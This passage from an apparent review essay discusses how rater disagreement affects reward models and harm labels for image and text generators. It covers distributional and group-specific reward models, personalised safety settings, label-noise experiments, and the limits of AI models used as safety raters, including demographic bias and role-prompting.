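Zhang and colleagues tried this on their chatbot data. Their best version predicted how likely raters were to give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It rated a disputed pair of answers as more divisive than an agreed one about 65% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for ordinary reward models. It was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred answer, but another version that predicted an average and a spread lost no accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution over ordered grades.

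Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices alone can't determine the spread of an output's scores, because doubling every average score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They prove that two additional yes-or-no questions about each output are enough to determine both the average and the spread.

For example, raters could say whether a picture is at least acceptable (a score of 0 or more) and whether it is clearly safe (1 or more). If 84% say yes to the first question and 50% to the second, the average score and the standard deviation are both 1. If the first figure is only 69%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues got these extra labels from other reward models and AI judges. Such labels are cheap, but they can't reveal disagreements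 that those models don't detect.

Wang and colleagues let the distribution take any shape, including one with two peaks. Their model turns random noise into a score, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture, and repeats this 32 times for each answer. On HelpSteer2, it produced multiple peaks for 38% of the answers on which raters were within a point of each other, and for 63% of those that received both low and high scores. The model clearly detects some of the disagreement, but it also often predicts disagreement where raters nearly agreed.

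The spread in scores can be used to set aside uncertain decisions or to lower the scores of answers. On one harmlessness test, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.5% when the model set aside the 30% of decisions it was least sure about, which a developer could send to human raters. When the model had to choose among three answers, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average score raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.8%. The penalty would still matter for a picture that most people accept but a few find hateful, because it would lower that picture's score.

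A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 74.8 on a general test, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't measure harm. The standard setup also averages the 32 scores into one before training, so the gain may not come from the information about disagreement.

### A separate model for each group

Rastogi and colleagues found that groups of raters differ on average in how they score generated images, so a developer could train a separate model on each group's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups. They used direct preference optimization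 (DPO), which trains a generator on chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the toxicity score. But agreement within each gender was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both), so a model trained on women's ratings would still combine the judgments of women who disagree with one another.

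The way the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the raters' gender:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the advantage over a majority vote probably doesn't come only from having more training data. The last row is less informative because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which left very little data for training on unanimous ratings. A language model scored the toxicity, and answers with lower scores weren't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted.

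A developer with several group models still has to decide which one to use for a picture that everyone will see. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions MaxMin-RLHF, a method that aims to improve results for the group the model serves worst. In the example with the strong minority, this could favour the picture that the 20% consider safer. But finding the worst-served group requires comparing scores between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Asking raters whether each picture is acceptable would help here too.

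### Safety settings for each user

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) go further and fit the limits to the individual user in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They invented 1,000 users with different ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to guess what each would want to ban. They then made 44,100 training pairs. If a user had banned violence, the harmless picture counted as better. If the user allowed it, the violent picture counted as better for a violent prompt.

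They added a small component to the image generator SDXL that takes the user's profile into account. In their tests, 68% of the modified model's images stayed within the user's limits, compared with 57% for the best alternative, which rewrote the prompt to suit the user. For users who weren't in the training data, the figures were 65% and 54%. With the strictest profile, the rate of inappropriate images fell from 58% to under 10%.

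About a third of the images still broke the user's limits, which is a lot for someone who has asked never to see self-harm. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4.1-mini both generated the users' preferences and evaluated the results. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its output, but none of the preferences came from real users.

Guessing a user's limits from their religion or mental health also invites stereotyping. In a test on an older generator, 51% of images passed with explicit lists of banned and allowed content, compared with 38% with personal profiles and 64% with both. Lei and colleagues recommend letting users choose their settings instead of inferring them. This fits the finding that demographic traits poorly predict an individual's ratings of text.

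The main objection to personal settings is that some limits shouldn't depend on the user. A setting that hides pictures a user doesn't want to see doesn't protect the people in them. A user who allows hateful images usually isn't the person the images insult, and a user who wants to undress a classmate in an image has no right to consent on the classmate's behalf. Lei and colleagues partly accept this objection. They propose a "universal safety floor" for material such as child sexual abuse images, and keep illegal content, copyright infringement and political content out of the personal settings.

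However, they let users decide about hate and harassment. Personal settings make more sense for gore or consensual nudity, where the viewer is the main person affected. Moving hate into the universal floor would protect its targets better, but it would require one definition of hate for everybody. The disputed cases would return, and personalisation couldn't settle them.

### Which steps have researchers measured?

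Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of bad labels in image generation in *When Preferences Diverge*. They randomly reversed some of the labels in a large collection of votes on which of two images people preferred, then trained two image generators on the result. The table shows the ImageReward scores for the generators' pictures.

| Labels reversed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
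| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.66 |

For the older generator, reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of the benefit of training. But the votes were about general appeal, and the errors were random. When raters overlook stereotypes, their errors follow a pattern, and simulations by Reidsma and Carletta suggest that such errors can do more damage than random ones.

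The researchers address this by giving less weight to pairs whose labels don't fit what the model has learned from the other pairs. This makes sense when a rater carelessly votes for a blurry picture, but it would be risky for harm labels, because a vote from the only rater who recognised a stereotype would look like the same kind of mistake.

The evidence for the whole process is uneven:

| Step | Status |
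| --- | --- |
| Reward models score disputed pairs confidently | measured on chatbot answers, mostly for disputes unrelated to harm |
| General image reward models favour unsafe pictures | measured on pairs of images |
| Wrong labels make an image generator worse | measured for general appeal, with random errors |
| Discarding minority ratings makes a generator more harmful | measured on text, with software judging toxicity |
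| Training on harm ratings makes a video generator safer | measured once, with little effect |
| Disputed harm labels make an image or video generator more harmful | inferred from the other steps |

A developer could test the last step by training two generators on the SafeSora data. The first would use the original harm choices, and the second would use the same choices, reversed only where the less safe video had a discrimination tag. If raters who hadn't seen the labels found more discrimination in the second generator's videos but no more gore, the difference would show how much overlooking one harm in the labels affects the output.

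## Can AI models replace human raters?

An automated judge is a language or vision-language model that rates content in place of a person. Automated judges can settle many clear cases, but their ratings match those of some groups of people better than others. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group often doesn't fix this, and sometimes makes it worse.

AI models can rate harmful images quickly and cheaply, without anyone having to look at them. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 93,499 scores from one model in about three hours on six graphics cards, while DIVE's 637 crowd raters needed roughly 390 hours in total for 32,000 responses. A model also doesn't get tired, and with fixed settings it gives nearly the same answer every time. But it may refuse to rate some images. When Kharlapenko and colleagues asked recent models to rate 582 generated sexual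 images, two of the models refused or failed on more than 40%.

A model's consistency can be misleading. A model that overlooks a stereotype will probably overlook it again on the next run, whereas a panel of five people might include one who objects. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models as safety raters and reported a reliability of 0.87 and a low "demographic sensitivity" of 0.12. The paper takes this as evidence that the ratings are demographically robust. But if groups of people judge the material differently, a model whose ratings hardly vary with demographics is missing those differences.

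### Why agreement with the majority isn't enough

Researchers usually test a judge against the majority vote of human raters. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 images, and a small minority of raters objects to 100 that everyone else accepts. Three very different judges could get these results:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Flags among the minority's 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the majority every time | 100% | 0 |
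| Copies the majority, but sides with the minority on its 100 images | 90% | 100 |
| Copies the majority, but makes 100 random mistakes | 90% | about 10 |

The test scores the judge that ignores the minority completely higher than the others, and it can't distinguish the judge that represents the minority from the one that makes random mistakes. Adding more images wouldn't help, because the majority label doesn't record who disagreed.

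*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with the full spread of ratings from each demographic group, on texts that people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. This is a better test than comparing averages, which can hide differences between groups. For example, four men and four women gave one Reddit comment the same average score for offensiveness, but the men's ratings stayed near the middle of the scale while the women's ranged from one end to the other.

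When the prompt mentioned no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White raters and raters with a college degree. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions were closer to White raters than to Black raters by an average of 0.047. This gap is small, but a developer who used such a model to rate thousands of texts would repeat the same bias across all of them. The models matched men and women about equally well.

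### Models and memes from several countries

*Multi3Hate* also tested five large vision-language models, including GPT-4o, on its 300 memes. It tried each model on all five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt, for 50 combinations. In 42 of them, the model's labels matched the US panel's better than any other country's.

On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the US labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones. The five-person US panel matched 67% of the Indian labels, so it would have been a slightly better substitute for Indian raters than GPT-4o.

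Some of the 42 results may reflect leniency more than American values. The US panel flagged the fewest memes, so a judge that never flagged anything would match 49% of the US labels but only 37% to 45% of those from other countries. The model InternVL2 had similar results on the Hindi memes when it saw only the picture, matching 48% of the US labels and 41% to 46% of the others. But a judge that never flagged anything would show a gap of only 9 points between the US and India, so leniency alone can't explain GPT-4o's gap of almost 13.

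Changing the language of the instructions didn't remove the tilt. When Qwen2-VL was given Hindi instructions for the Hindi memes, its agreement with the Indian labels rose by about 5 points, but its agreement with the German, Mexican and Chinese labels rose by at least as much. It seems to have improved at the task in general without moving closer to Indian raters in particular. Naming the target country in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's agreement with that country's labels by 1 to 3 points.

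These memes came from an English-language website, and the models date from 2024. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a partly newer set of models on memes made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed hate and false alarms. The last column gives the scores when models also saw one example of each label, chosen by native speakers.

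| Model | English instructions | Local-language instructions | Local-language instructions with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| CogVLM2 Chinese | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The researchers say that local-language instructions significantly improve detection, but without examples, those instructions helped only two of these six models. Examples are a more promising remedy, since adding them to local-language instructions improved the performance of all six models.

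Translating the captions into English lowered the scores. In one Arabic meme, a harmless complaint from a couple's argument became "You made me hate girls", which looks like hate speech in English. The experiment may overstate this effect, because the researchers translated only the separate caption and left the text inside the picture in the original language.

The study can't show whether the newer models still favour American judgments, because each set of memes had labels from its own research team and no two countries' raters judged the same memes.

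### Asking a model to play the missing rater

Recruiting people from 30 demographic groups takes time and money, so Rastogi and colleagues tried using a model in their place. They gave a small Gemma model the DIVE images and prompts with the same instructions the human raters received. In one version, they also told it to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Asian women of a certain generation.

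Without a role, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.024 with the human scores, which is close to guessing. With a role, the correlation was 0.23, meaning that the model and a rater put two images in the same order about six times in ten. Showing the model examples of ratings did not improve the results further.

The correlation rose by about the same amount, 0.19 to 0.23, for every gender, generation and ethnicity, so the increase may not reflect information the model had about each group. Being assigned a role may simply have made the model rate more carefully, whichever group the role named. Assigning the model the wrong group would test this. If a model told to answer as a young White man predicted older Black women's scores as well as one told to answer as an older Black woman, the demographic details would not explain the increase.

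A correlation of 0.23 is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Each group gave about one rating per image, so the researchers were in effect comparing the model with one person at a time. DIVE's raters agreed so poorly with each other that another human rater might not have predicted their ratings much better than the model did.

The Gemma model had only 4 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, though only on text, and found that larger models matched human ratings better overall but were no better at playing a role. The table shows this problem in their results for offensive comments. It compares the gap between each group's actual average and the overall average with how far the role shifted the scores of instruction-following models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

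| Group | Real difference | Shift when the model played the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women in this dataset found the comments no more offensive than other people did, but models gave higher offensiveness scores when asked to rate as women. Black raters did find the comments more offensive, and models asked to rate as Black people also raised their scores, but by about 50% too much. In both cases, assigning the role made the models' scores match the real group's less closely, especially for Black women. The scores seem to reflect an expectation that these groups take offence easily.

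*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that role prompts failed for the groups they were supposed to represent. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) lists several studies with mixed or negative results. According to earlier work cited in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), role prompts do better where people largely agree, but projects need them least in those cases.

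A more basic problem with using role-play to avoid recruitment is that developers can't tell whether a model rates images as Black women would without collecting ratings from Black women. A developer can do this once and then use the model on similar images, but would need to check again for a new kind of image or a new version of the model.

### CuRSE-Bench and hidden local meanings

Jang and colleagues built their benchmark around scenes that look ordinary to outsiders. One of its 10,709 prompts describes a man in a bright green cap posing beside his wife and her colleague. In China, putting a man in a green cap can mock him as a husband whose wife is unfaithful. Another prompt describes a cyclist's jersey with the number 1488, a neo-Nazi code.

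The construction had four steps:

1. A language model drafted entries for symbols, gestures and practices, drawing on catalogues of hate symbols, legal records and academic research. Each entry needed two independent sources.
2. Two student researchers for each of six world regions, at least one of them a native speaker, judged whether each entry was harmful there. Their kappa was 0.73, and an entry needed both researchers' approval.
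3. A language model wrote about seven everyday scenes for each of the 1,452 approved entries. It also checked that the scenes would look harmless elsewhere.
4. Student researchers and then native speakers from outside the team reviewed the prompts and dropped any that they didn't consider harmful in the region.

The judge was a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, which read a description of each scene, without a picture, and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the scene fitted a named type of harm, such as mockery. For the regional scores, the researchers told it that it was an anthropologist specialising in the region and gave it a paragraph of local knowledge. For the "culture-blind" scores, they told it that it had no particular cultural background.

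The regional judges gave an average of 7.74 and the culture-blind judge 6.92, a gap of 0.82 points. On 2,648 prompts with obvious harms, such as a gunman threatening a shop clerk, there was no gap. With newer and stronger models, the gap was also larger on the East Asian prompts (0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.82 for Gemini 3.5 Flash) than on the obvious harms (0.25 and 0.18).

But the culture-blind judge still recognized hidden harms. Its average was 6.92 for these and 6.65 for the obvious ones. Naming the type of harm probably helped, and telling a model that it has no cultural background doesn't remove its knowledge of what 1488 means.

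The gap also depends heavily on the wording of the judges' instructions. Only the regional judges were told to look for coded meanings. In a pilot with 120 prompts, the researchers gave this hint to every judge and told the regional ones not to inflate their scores, and the gap disappeared (−0.10). Jang and colleagues see the hint as giving away the answer, but developers could benefit from it, because adding one sentence to the instructions might help the culture-blind judge catch much of what it missed.

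The researchers argue that the gap between the full regional judge and the culture-blind one comes from local knowledge, not from the role. To show this, they kept the East Asian role and changed only the paragraph of knowledge. The judge averaged 7.67 with East Asian knowledge, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with European knowledge. European knowledge lowered the average, so the content of the paragraph matters. But East Asian knowledge added only 0.22 points, while the full gap on the East Asian prompts was 0.95. Most of that gap may therefore come from the role and its instructions.

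The largest weakness is that no person scored the scenes. The kappa of 0.73 measures agreement about the list of symbols, between researchers who could read the explanation of each symbol. The 26 native speakers from outside the team could only confirm or drop a prompt, and just two of them, a Brazilian and an Argentine, covered South America's 1,893 prompts. If people in East Asia would give the scenes a 6.5, the culture-blind judge would be the more accurate one.

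In some of their South American prompts, Jang and colleagues classed pictures of folk saints such as Santa Muerte under crime-related harms because criminals also use these images. Many law-abiding people pray to the same saints, and the researchers now call that classification provisional. A model playing a South American expert may repeat the view of the police and the newspapers, and only the saints' followers could say how the pictures look to them.

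### Dividing the work between models and people

Many projects could let models handle the clear cases and show people only the contested ones. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared automatic moderation tools with human ratings of 1,500 generated images. When the tools flagged an image, they were usually right, but they missed many harmful ones, especially stereotypes and hate. A project could therefore let a model reject obvious gore without showing it to anyone, but shouldn't assume that every image the model passes is safe.

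Disagreement between the policy raters and the two safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, would have been a poor way to find the contested cases in DIVE. They agreed most often about bias, where they also missed the most. If a project had sent only the pairs they disagreed on to a larger panel, it would have cut viewings by 60%, but the panel would have seen 57% of the violent pairs and only 28% of the bias pairs. It would be better to choose pairs by type of harm, with people rating a larger share of possible stereotypes even when the models agree.

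People should also check a random sample of the images the models pass, because checking only flagged images would never reveal the harmful ones the models missed. If 2% of the passed images are harmful, a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, although someone still has to recognise it. *FVH-Bench* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for this kind of check, in which three people rate each of 300 generated images without seeing the model's scores. The images are chosen from across the range of those scores.

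Researchers can also collect more human ratings from groups that a model predicts badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* describes a method that does this, using a small number of human ratings to correct the model's estimates. In a test with 200 human ratings of offensive text, about 26 came from people over 50, compared with about 22 under a standard method. The shift is modest, but the group's own ratings still inform the result.

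Sharing the work with AI models reduces human raters' total exposure to harmful images but can make each working day worse. For example, a set of 10,000 generated images might contain 8,000 that are harmless, 1,000 that are plainly gruesome and 1,000 that are contested. Each image needs five ratings, and a rater can rate 200 images a day.

| | People rate everything | People rate only contested images |
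| --- | --- | --- |
| Days of work | 250 | 25 |
| Viewings of gruesome or contested images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Gruesome or contested images per rater per day | 40 | 200 |

Raters see half as many possibly harmful pictures in total, but each rater sees five times as many a day because the harmless ones are gone. Contested pictures are often less gory than those the model has removed, so the days may not be five times as distressing. But for a rater from a group that the pictures insult, 200 possible slurs a day could be worse than the earlier mix.

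The employer can prevent this by limiting each person to 40 such images a day and giving them other work the rest of the time. The project would still need only half as many upsetting viewings as before, but it would need five times as many raters as the cheapest schedule. A company that adopts automated judges mainly to save money therefore has a reason not to set the limit.
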